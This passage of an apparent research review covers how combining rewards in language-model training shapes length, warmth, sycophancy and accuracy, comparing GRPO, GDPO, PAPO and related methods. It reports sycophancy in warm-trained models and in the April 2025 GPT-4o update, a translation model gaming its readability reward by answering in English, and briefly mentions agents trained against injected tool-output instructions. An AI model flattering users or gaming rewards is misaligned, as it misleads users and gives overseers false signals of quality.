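| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.8 | +0.575 | 1.2 | +0.7 |
| Correct, 9,000 tokens | 0.1 | −0.125 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Wrong (both) | 0 | −0.225 | 0 | −0.5 |

With the fixed penalty, the long correct solution has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely. If the short solution was a lucky guess, this trains the policy away from the method that works. The relative penalty still favours the shorter solution, but it reinforces both. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the formula for the relative penalty, but varies its strength with the difficulty of the question, whereas here the strength is 0.2.

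Other designs try to preserve the reasoning that hard problems need. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one method that adjusts the penalty during training according to the model's current accuracy, and another that penalizes long responses less.

Experiments confirm that the design of a length penalty affects both accuracy and length. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared several penalties on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A fixed penalty for every reasoning step severely lowered accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Spreading a total penalty evenly over the steps gave an average accuracy of 53.4% with 4,676 tokens. The paper's own method, which distributes the penalty unevenly, reached the same accuracy with 3,486 tokens, a quarter fewer. The evenly spread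 penalty was therefore not on the Pareto front for accuracy and length.

A model can shorten its reasoning only so far before it loses accuracy. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters and found that accuracy stayed fairly stable as reasoning got much shorter. In some cases, a model could still find the right answer with 90% less reasoning. But accuracy collapsed once reasoning fell below a threshold that depended on the model's ability. The smaller model also shortened its reasoning much less than the larger one, which suggests that it needed more of the steps.

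Accuracy losses at moderate lengths are therefore more likely to come from a flawed reward, and losses below the threshold from a genuine trade-off. To locate the threshold, a developer could train the same starting model at several average lengths, with the same problems and number of training steps, and try several penalties at each length. The developer should report accuracy separately for easy and hard problems, because an average can hide a collapse on the hard ones. If accuracy on hard problems falls at about the same length under every penalty, the trade-off is probably genuine for that model.

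### Training models to be warmer

In their main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a warmer style makes models less accurate. They took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of users' chats with ChatGPT, and asked GPT-4o to make the 3,667 replies warmer while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

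The researchers tested each model on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, both before and after training it to be warm. They also added sentences to the questions in which the user expressed an emotion, described a relationship with the model or stated a false belief. For example, a user might say they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were.

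| Question | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No added sentence | 7.4 |
| User expresses admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11.0 |
| User states a false belief and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the 7.4-point average for plain questions. Average increases on the four tests ranged from 4.9 points for general knowledge to 8.6 for medicine.

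The researchers checked several other explanations for the effect. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 points to 7.0.

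The most informative control is the concise, neutral training described earlier, which the researchers call *cold*. It used the same conversations, and the cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, so fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't always harm accuracy. When the researchers instructed three of the models to be warm without fine-tuning them, accuracy also tended to fall, but by less and not as consistently.

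### Does the loss come from warmth or from the data?

Shi and colleagues object that the study never trained a model on the original, unrewritten replies, so some of the loss could come from training on conversations, which differ from the short factual questions in the tests. They built a larger dataset of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and trained three 8-billion-parameter models on either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table shows the change in each score, in percentage points, after training on each type of reply.

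| Test | Llama-3.1: original, warm | Qwen3: original, warm | DeepSeek-R1: original, warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −9, −9 | −9, −6 | −3, −2 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −2, −6 | −5, −9 | −14, −5 |
| MedQA (medicine) | −2, −3 | −3, −4 | −10, −9 |
| MASK (honesty under pressure) | −16, −8 | +32, +34 | −26, −11 |

On the first three tests, the original replies lowered accuracy by 6.3 points on average and the warm ones by 5.9, so warmth did not add to the average drop in these models. MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressed, such as by a request to argue that the Moon landing was a hoax. Scores on MASK changed a lot, but again in the same direction for both kinds of reply.

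Differences in model size, training data and scoring may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Ibrahim and colleagues did their cold training only on models with 32 billion parameters or more. Llama-8b, their only model as small as those of Shi and colleagues, was also the only one to lose general knowledge. Fine-tuning on ShareGPT may damage small models whatever the tone. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations and scored most answers by exact match or multiple choice instead of judging free text.

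Neither comparison isolates tone completely. GPT-4o rewrote the cold replies, and it is a stronger model than the early ChatGPT versions that produced much of ShareGPT, so the rewrites could be better training data than the originals. The warm replies get the same benefit, which might hide some of the harm from warmth in the experiment by Shi and colleagues.

Their objection is also weaker for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth. In their sycophancy test, the user states a view on philosophy, politics or research and then asks for the model's opinion. The untrained models already agreed with the user 94% to 96% of the time, so warmth could hardly make them worse. Ibrahim and colleagues tested false beliefs about facts, and found that warmth reduced accuracy more there than on plain questions.

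Shi and colleagues also ran a small reinforcement-learning experiment that doesn't use ShareGPT. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model mainly for empathy, as scored by an AI judge. Its empathy rose from 3.59 to 3.92 on a test of mental-health questions scored from 1 to 5. Its scores fell from 35% to 29% on general knowledge and from 26% to 20% on honesty under pressure, while its accuracy stayed at 77% on misconceptions and rose from 61% to 63% on medicine. The experiment was a single run and had no comparison model trained on the same prompts with a different reward, so it can't show that rewarding empathy caused the losses.

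### Where warmth and agreement overlap

A model can correct a false belief kindly. It can tell a sad user who believes the Earth is flat that it is sorry they feel down, and that the Earth is round. But the training data may still link warmth to agreement. The rewriting instructions, printed in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the first version of the *Nature* paper, were to keep the facts the same while reassuring users and validating their feelings. A model trained on such replies could learn to validate beliefs as well. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists.

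The scores for warmth and sycophancy may also overlap. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which develops a questionnaire for rating sycophancy, found a link between a model's perceived empathy and its perceived sycophancy. Warmth can also influence raters without their noticing. In the user study *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants agreed with a warm chatbot more often when it was wrong, though only 7 mentioned its warmth when asked for comments. Raters who react this way would give high scores to warm, incorrect answers. OpenAI has acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, which probably contributed to a sycophantic ChatGPT update in 2025.

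The overlap also appears inside models. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues used *steering*, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs. In Llama 2 7B, the vectors for warmth and sycophancy pointed in similar directions. Steering against sycophancy lowered the sycophancy score from 85.0 to 46.0, but also lowered the warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. Steering towards warmth at the same time brought warmth back up only to 30.0. Mathematically separating the two directions raised it to about 43 with no increase in sycophancy, so part of the link was avoidable. The rest may come from how the model represents the two traits, or from test questions that measure both at once.

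Anthropic also attributes one of its own results to a trade-off between warmth and avoiding sycophancy. In late 2025 it had its models continue older conversations in which an earlier model may have been sycophantic, and checked whether they changed course. Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately 37% of the time, and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which users could find excessive, and had reduced the pushback in Opus 4.5. This explanation is an interpretation, not a controlled result, because the two models differ in many other ways and Opus 4.5 did very well on a different sycophancy test.

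### How warm can a model be without losing accuracy?

The prompt experiments by Shi and colleagues come closest to tracing a front for warmth and accuracy. The table gives the empathy score (1 to 5) on the mental-health questions and the average accuracy on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA.

| System prompt | GPT-4o-mini: empathy, accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: empathy, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Concise and unemotional | 3.7, 76.9% | 3.5, 65.2% |
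| Accuracy first, warmth second | 3.8, 78.3% | 3.8, 68.8% |
| Moderately warm | 4.2, 77.2% | 4.0, 65.2% |
| Extremely warm | 4.7, 75.8% | 4.7, 63.2% |
| Like a close friend | 4.3, 72.0% | 4.7, 56.6% |

Neither model lost accuracy with the moderately warm prompt compared with the unemotional one. Asking for accuracy first made both models slightly warmer and more accurate than the unemotional prompt did. The largest losses came from the "close friend" prompt, which Shi and colleagues took from Ibrahim and colleagues' study. The extremely warm prompt produced at least as much empathy in both models with a much smaller loss of accuracy, so most of the loss from the "close friend" prompt is only an apparent trade-off. Part of GPT-4o-mini's loss may be a scoring effect, because TriviaQA requires an exact match and can mark a correct but chatty paraphrase wrong. The extremely warm prompt still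 caused some loss, and nobody has shown whether a better prompt would remove it.

The effects also vary between models and tasks. On grade-school mathematics, the "close friend" prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 91.5% to 84.6% but raised Llama's from 39.0% to 64.6%. The detailed instructions may have helped Llama, the weaker model, organize its reasoning.

Better-matched training data can also reduce the loss of accuracy. Shi and colleagues trained the same three 8-billion-parameter models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, all with warm answers. Accuracy on the three factual tests changed by at most 3 points, but honesty under pressure fell by 9 to 23 points. Empathy on the mental-health questions changed by +0.14, −0.39 and +0.09, compared with +0.81, +0.05 and +0.94 after warm ShareGPT training. The models may therefore have lost less accuracy partly because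 they gained less warmth.

They also tried matching the tone to the subject, with firm answers for mistaken users, professional ones for medical questions and warm ones for emotional support. All three models were then 7 to 29 points more honest under pressure than with uniform warmth. Matching tone can help a policy score well on both dimensions if users who need comfort and users who need correction ask different questions. It helps less with a sad user who believes something false, because that user needs both comfort and correction.

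Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, instead rewrote the users' messages in the training data to be more confrontational and paired them with warm, calming replies. The resulting models were warmer than the starting models and produced fewer harmful responses than models trained on ordinary warm rewrites. This approach is similar to the warm disagreement that Ibrahim and colleagues recommend. The experiment was mainly about safety, but all four models lost a little accuracy on a secondary multiple-choice test of general knowledge. OpenAI reported a similar success when it made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* quotes the company as saying it saw no rise in sycophancy in internal tests, but OpenAI did not explain how it tested this.

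The evidence suggests that the loss of factual accuracy is a side effect of the training data, at least in small models. Agreement with false beliefs seems more likely to come from a learned link between warmth and validation, which flawed ratings could strengthen. A decisive experiment would vary warmth and validation separately. The same model would rewrite the same conversations in four ways, combining a warm or neutral tone with replies that either correct users' mistakes or avoid contradicting them. All four sets should have the same average length. Researchers would train one model on each set, stopping at the same KL divergence from the starting model. A fifth model, trained on the original replies, would show how much damage comes from fine-tuning alone.

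If both warm models made more errors than their neutral counterparts, warmth itself would be the cause. If errors rose only in the models that had learned to avoid contradicting users, developers could keep the warmth and change the training data. People should also rate how warm the replies seem. If they consistently rate kind corrections as colder than kind agreement, part of the conflict comes from what people mean by warmth, and better training data would not remove that part.

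## What happens in training when conflict is mistaken for independence?

Most training methods add up a response's scores regardless of how the reward dimensions relate. If the dimensions vary independently, the sum works roughly as a developer would expect, pushing the policy towards every reward with a positive weight, and more strongly towards those with larger weights. If the dimensions conflict, the sum can exaggerate trivial differences between responses, or even push the policy away from a reward the developer wanted to raise. Weights and stopping points that suit each dimension on its own can also be wrong for the combination.

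### Adding rewards hides which one moved

Much of the evidence concerns GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses. GRPO adds up each response's rewards and calculates

advantage = (total reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Because GRPO compares responses only with others in their group, it doesn't need a second network to predict how well a response should score.

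*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the responses total 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.71, and the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If they total 0 and 2, the average and standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. A response that earns both rewards gets no more credit than one that earns only one, and the advantage doesn't depend on which reward it earned.

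The paper's method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch. Before that last step, totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of ±0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.41.

GDPO helps when one response is better on both rewards, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between the rewards. Suppose three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives each response an advantage of zero. GDPO computes a non-zero advantage for each reward, but with equal weights the two cancel. The first response, for example, gets 0.58 − 0.58 = 0. Liu and colleagues' claim that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here is therefore true only of each reward taken separately.

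Separate normalization matters more when conflicting rewards have different scales. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that in a large group, the correlation between reward i and GRPO's advantage is

(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ × σᵢ),

where σᵢ is the reward's standard deviation, σ is that of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of the reward's covariances with the other rewards. Suppose helpfulness has a standard deviation of 5 and concision has one of 1. If they are independent, concision has a correlation of +0.20 with the advantage, which is weak but in the right direction. If their correlation is −0.5, their covariance is −2.5, and the formula gives (1 − 2.5) / 4.58 = −0.33. Training now favours less concise responses, even though the developer added concision as a reward. Normalizing the two rewards separately gives each of them a correlation of +0.5 with the advantage.

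Ichihara and colleagues found an extreme case when they trained small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more. GRPO raised a Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by replying in simple English, which earned a readability score of 0.99. GPT-4o-mini preferred the GRPO model to the starting model in only 36% of comparisons. When the researchers normalized each reward separately, GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model in 69%.

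Liu and colleagues report smaller but fairly consistent gains for GDPO. The table covers two of their tasks: calling software tools and solving AIME competition problems in at most 4,000 tokens.

| Task and model | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, Qwen2.5-1.5B: accuracy, correct format | 30.2%, 76.3% | 32.8%, 80.7% |
| Tools, Qwen2.5-3B: accuracy, correct format | 39.2%, 81.6% | 40.9%, 82.2% |
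| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B: accuracy, over the limit | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B: accuracy, over the limit | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B: accuracy, over the limit | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

The tool results are averages over five runs. A simpler fix, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, failed because the 1.5-billion-parameter model then never produced the correct format.

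Other groups have had mixed results with GDPO. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) reports that GDPO beat GRPO at training models to describe images, with rewards for correctness, coverage and fluency. But *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, lists four failed attempts with variants of GDPO. One ran out of memory. The collection attributes the failure of the plain version, which had five rewards, to a diluted correctness reward.

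The formulas make this dilution plausible. If five unrelated rewards are normalized and added, each correlates with the advantage at only 1/√5, or about 0.45, so correctness has no more influence than a check on formatting. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) also points out that GDPO in effect divides each reward's weight by its standard deviation on that prompt. In a group of 16 responses, a formatting check that only one response fails has a standard deviation of 0.25, and a correctness reward that half of them earn has one of 0.52, so the formatting check gets about twice the weight.

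### Opposed rewards inflate small differences

GRPO's standard deviation also depends on how the rewards correlate. If two rewards each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is ρ, the variance of their sum is 2 + 2ρ. The table shows the advantage of a response whose total is 0.5 above the group average.

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| +0.9 | 1.95 | 0.26 |
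| 0 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| −0.9 | 0.45 | 1.12 |

The same difference in total reward produces an advantage about 3.2 times as large at a correlation of −0.9 as it does when the rewards are independent. The typical advantage is no larger, because the totals also differ less when the rewards cancel. But a prompt whose responses are almost equally good overall affects the policy as much as one with some clearly better responses.

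The variation left after the rewards cancel may also be mostly noise. Suppose each score has a variance of 1, and a tenth of that is random error, unrelated between the two scores. With independent rewards, error makes up a tenth of the total's variance. At a correlation of −0.9, the total's variance is only 0.2 and the two errors account for all of it, so GRPO would train the policy at full strength on random error.

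*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes the same risk and adopts GDPO as the solution. GDPO avoids inflating the small differences on a single prompt with opposed rewards, because its last rescaling uses the whole batch. But if the rewards are opposed on most prompts, the batch's standard deviation also shrinks, and the small differences are inflated again.

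Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) argue in *CorrGRPO* that the dependence on correlation is useful because it adapts the size of updates to how the rewards relate. Their only objection is that large-scale rewards dominate it. In their example with three rewards, the third accounts for 91% of the variance of the total, so the close correlation between the other two hardly matters. CorrGRPO therefore divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations instead of the covariances. This corrects for differences in scale but not for conflict. When two rewards each have a variance of 1, the two sums are equal, so the 3.2-fold inflation remains.

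The researchers compared the methods on code generation with seven rewards, including ones for running without errors, passing every test and running fast. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four coding benchmarks.

| Qwen2.5-Coder size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3 billion | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
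| 7 billion | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

CorrGRPO did best at every size, while GDPO clearly beat GRPO only at the largest.

They also trained agents to complete users' tasks while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. These goals can conflict, since an agent that uses no tools is safe but useless. On one test, a combined score for usefulness and security rose from 60% with GRPO to 90% with CorrGRPO for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 84% to 86% for a 7-billion-parameter model. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 80.3% to 79.6%.

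It isn't clear that handling correlation produced these gains. Within each group, CorrGRPO multiplies all of GRPO's advantages by the same positive number, so it favours the same responses as GRPO. It only changes how much each prompt counts and how strong the rewards are relative to any KL penalty. When just one reward varies within a group, CorrGRPO divides by 1, so some of the benefit may come from skipping GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

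*Whitening* goes further by transforming the normalized rewards so that they are uncorrelated before adding them. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) adopted it in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* because GDPO still counts overlapping rewards twice and lets opposed ones cancel. They trained Meituan's LongCat-Flash model with whitening and a new way of normalizing each reward, and report better writing and instruction-following.

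For two rewards with equal weights and variances, whitening only divides their sum by √(1 + ρ). At a correlation of −0.9, this multiplies the advantages by 3.2, the same inflation as in GRPO. Three of the four tasks in the LongCat-Flash experiment used exactly two rewards, so on those tasks whitening mainly changed each task's weight in training.

### A weight is not a priority

Developers often give a secondary reward a smaller weight and expect the policy to put the main reward first. Liu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to improve. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, and its correctness fell at first.

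With the 7-billion-parameter model, they then lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME answers over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It rose clearly only at 0.25.

One reason is that GRPO divides differences in reward by their standard deviation, so when only the secondary reward varies, its weight has no effect. Suppose all four responses to a hard problem are wrong, and two of them are short. With a length weight of 1, the short responses have an advantage of +0.87 and the long ones −0.87. With a weight of 0.25, the differences and their standard deviation both shrink to a quarter, so the advantages are still ±0.87. This effect may have been smaller in Liu and colleagues' runs because they also used dynamic sampling, which usually discards prompts whose answers are all right or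 all wrong. Another likely reason is that writing less raises the length reward on every prompt, while each problem needs a different solution.

Their remedy is to give the length reward only if the answer is correct. With the original rewards and equal weights, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both get 1 point. With the conditional reward, every wrong answer gets 0, a long correct answer gets 1 and a short correct answer gets 2. The table gives the AIME results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with equal weights.

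| Training | Accuracy | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, original length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, original length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, the conditional reward made the model more accurate than the starting model, and the share of answers over the limit fell from 86% to 12%. The weight on length also became easier to use, because lowering it now steadily increased the share of long answers.

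These figures suggest that the original weights may have worked as specified. Under GDPO, replacing the original length reward with the conditional one raised accuracy by 4.6 points and the share of answers over the length limit by 12.1 points. A weighted sum favours that exchange only if the weight on length is below 4.6 / 12.1 = 0.38. Liu and colleagues saw the behaviour change between 0.5 and 0.25, which is only a rough match because GDPO applies its weights to normalized rewards and the model did not train on AIME. But a weight sets a rate of exchange between two rewards, so it can't express the rule that correctness always comes first.

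*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) builds that rule into the advantage. The paper uses the term *advantage priority inversion* for when the secondary reward reverses the direction of an update. For example, a wrong answer might have an advantage of −0.5 for correctness and +1.2 for brevity. The sum is +0.7, so training makes the wrong answer more likely.

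Their method, PAPO, simply adds the two advantages if they have the same sign. If the signs differ, it uses

A = A_main × (1 − tanh(α|A_second| / |A_main|)),

where α is the weight on the secondary reward. The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1, so the secondary reward can shrink the main advantage but never reverse it. In the example, with α = 1, the result is about −0.008. GRPO then centres the advantages again, which can still change their signs, but a wrong answer never ends up with a higher advantage than a correct one.

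The researchers trained Qwen3-8B for correctness and for staying under 8,000 tokens. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests.

| Training | Accuracy | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.4% | 56.7% |
| GRPO | 51.0% | 81.2% |
| GDPO | 50.9% | 77.6% |
| PAPO with GRPO | 59.9% | 87.6% |

PAPO dominates the other results, so the loss of accuracy under GRPO only looked like a trade-off. Some of these tests are small. The largest gain, from 46.7% to 70.0% on AIME 2024, is 7 more problems out of 30. But accuracy also rose from 84.4% to 89.8% on a test with 500 problems.

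PAPO doesn't handle one case, when every answer to a problem is wrong. The advantage for correctness is then zero, but the formula still applies the full advantage for brevity, so the policy learns to give shorter wrong answers to the problems it always fails.

### Safe stopping points move

Because reward models are imperfect, real quality tends to fall once training pushes a reward too high. A developer with two reward models might find the best stopping level for each separately, then train on both up to those levels. This assumes that raising one reward doesn't change how high the other can safely go.

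Suppose real quality depends on the two rewards as follows:

quality = 4r₁ + 4r₂ − r₁² − r₂² − r₁r₂.

The last term represents harm that the rewards cause together, for instance because both encourage longer answers. With r₂ at 0, quality peaks at 4 when r₁ is 2, and the same holds with the rewards swapped. But if both rewards reach 2, quality is still 4, so the second reward has added nothing. The best joint levels are 1.33 each, where quality is 5.33. If the last term were positive, the best joint levels would be higher than the separate ones.

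Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues found such a shift in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024). They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations, using one reward for matching the wording of a reference reply and another for matching its intent, such as asking a question. In place of human ratings, they averaged several automatic measures of the text's quality and diversity. When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to the data from both sets of runs, and its highest point lay at different reward levels from the peaks found with each reward alone.

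To test whether the difference mattered, the researchers trained models to hold both rewards at chosen levels while staying close to the starting model. Levels chosen for the two rewards together gave better results than levels chosen for each one separately. Raising the levels by 10% made the results worse because training again pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful.

The experiment used only one small model, one dataset and one pair of rewards. The paper attributes the shift to the correlation between the rewards, but the experiment didn't vary that correlation. It showed only that the best levels for the two rewards together differ from the best levels for each alone. The method also needs some access to the real measure of quality, which in practice means paying for human ratings during training.

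Fixed weights that balance two rewards over a short run may also fail in a longer one. The researchers tuned the weights of an ordinary weighted sum on runs of 128,000 steps, then trained for three times as long. The results were less stable than those of the method that held each reward at its level.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In a well-known case, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The model had started to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

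OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. It reports that the update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the company tests many small changes to training independently before combining them into one model. The combined model did well in offline tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

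OpenAI is more cautious about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model more sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention a weakened primary reward.

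It is therefore only a reasonable inference that the thumbs-up reward conflicted with the primary reward. OpenAI has not published the weights, the correlation between the rewards, or a version of the model trained without the new reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites the company's account among evidence that is mostly observational and does not show whether the reward, the optimizer or their combination strengthens sycophancy.

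The formulas above at least show how adding a reward can weaken an existing one. If a system normalizes and adds two unrelated rewards, each has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. Adding a third unrelated reward lowers this to 0.58, so a new reward weakens the others even when it doesn't conflict with them. If the third reward has a correlation of −0.5 with the primary one, the primary reward's correlation with the advantage falls by half, to 0.35. A developer who assumed the rewards were independent would expect it to fall only to 0.58. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its system combined rewards in this way.

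OpenAI's tests of the combined model also failed to cover the quality that got worse, so measuring the interaction between the known rewards might not have been enough to catch the decline.

### Treating compatible rewards as opposed

The opposite mistake, taking independence for conflict, is harder to notice because no score has to fall. The policy ends up worse than it could have been, and the developer may never train the better version.

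Sometimes the damage is visible, as when Olaleye and colleagues whitened rewards that already rose and fell together. In one experiment on mathematics problems, they gave accuracy a weight of 1 and correct formatting a weight of 0.3. The two rewards were nearly identical by construction, with a correlation of about 0.98. Whitening removes what the rewards share, so the weights became 2.94 for accuracy and −2.01 for formatting. A correct answer with bad formatting then had a larger advantage than one with good formatting, and the average formatting reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

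They prove that for two rewards with weights a and b, where a is larger, the weight on the second becomes negative when the correlation exceeds

2ab / (a² + b²).

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the limit is a correlation of 0.55, which is not unusual between two measures of quality. Equal weights never cause a reversal. In the researchers' tool-calling experiments, their full method's average training reward was almost 4% higher than GDPO's with three or four rewards. This gain may not come from whitening, because the method also normalizes rewards across the whole batch instead of within each prompt, and those experiments did not test the two changes separately. The method's accuracy on new examples was slightly lower than GDPO's with three rewards and 0.03 lower with four.

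Developers can also throw away useful data by removing every response with conflicting scores. *GPDPO* (2026) counts a response as conflicting if it is above the group average on one reward and below it on another. If two rewards are unrelated and symmetrically distributed, half of all responses meet this definition by chance. With four such rewards, seven in eight do, so a filter would discard most of the data even though no two rewards were opposed.

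GPDPO recovers some of what such a filter discards by comparing responses in pairs and using the pairs on which the rewards agree. Late in one training run, its average correctness reward was 1.63, against 1.42 for GRPO and 1.40 for an earlier method designed for conflicting rewards. Xu and colleagues saw a similar loss in preference training, where keeping only the consistent pairs preserved harmlessness but lost most of the gain in helpfulness.

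An unnecessary limit on a reward also lowers performance. When Moskovitz and colleagues set both reward levels 10% too low, quality rose faster at first but levelled off lower. A developer who caps warmth to protect accuracy could lose quality in the same way if a moderate increase in warmth would have done no harm.

Giving a secondary reward only when the main condition is met worked for length, but it can also be excessive. Yuan and colleagues object that it removes useful distinctions among responses that fail the main condition. *What Broke & Why* instead recommends always making secondary rewards depend on correctness. The better choice probably depends on whether the secondary reward can identify progress in a failed response.

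In the coding experiments by Hu and colleagues, the smallest model initially solved 1.75% of one set of problems, but 61% of its programs ran without errors. If the reward for running without errors had depended on passing every test, about 98% of the programs would have earned nothing from it, and the model would have had little to learn from. That condition would be unnecessary because the two rewards are in harmony: a program that runs is usually closer to a correct one than a program that crashes. A reward for brevity is different, because shortening a wrong answer doesn't bring it closer to being right.
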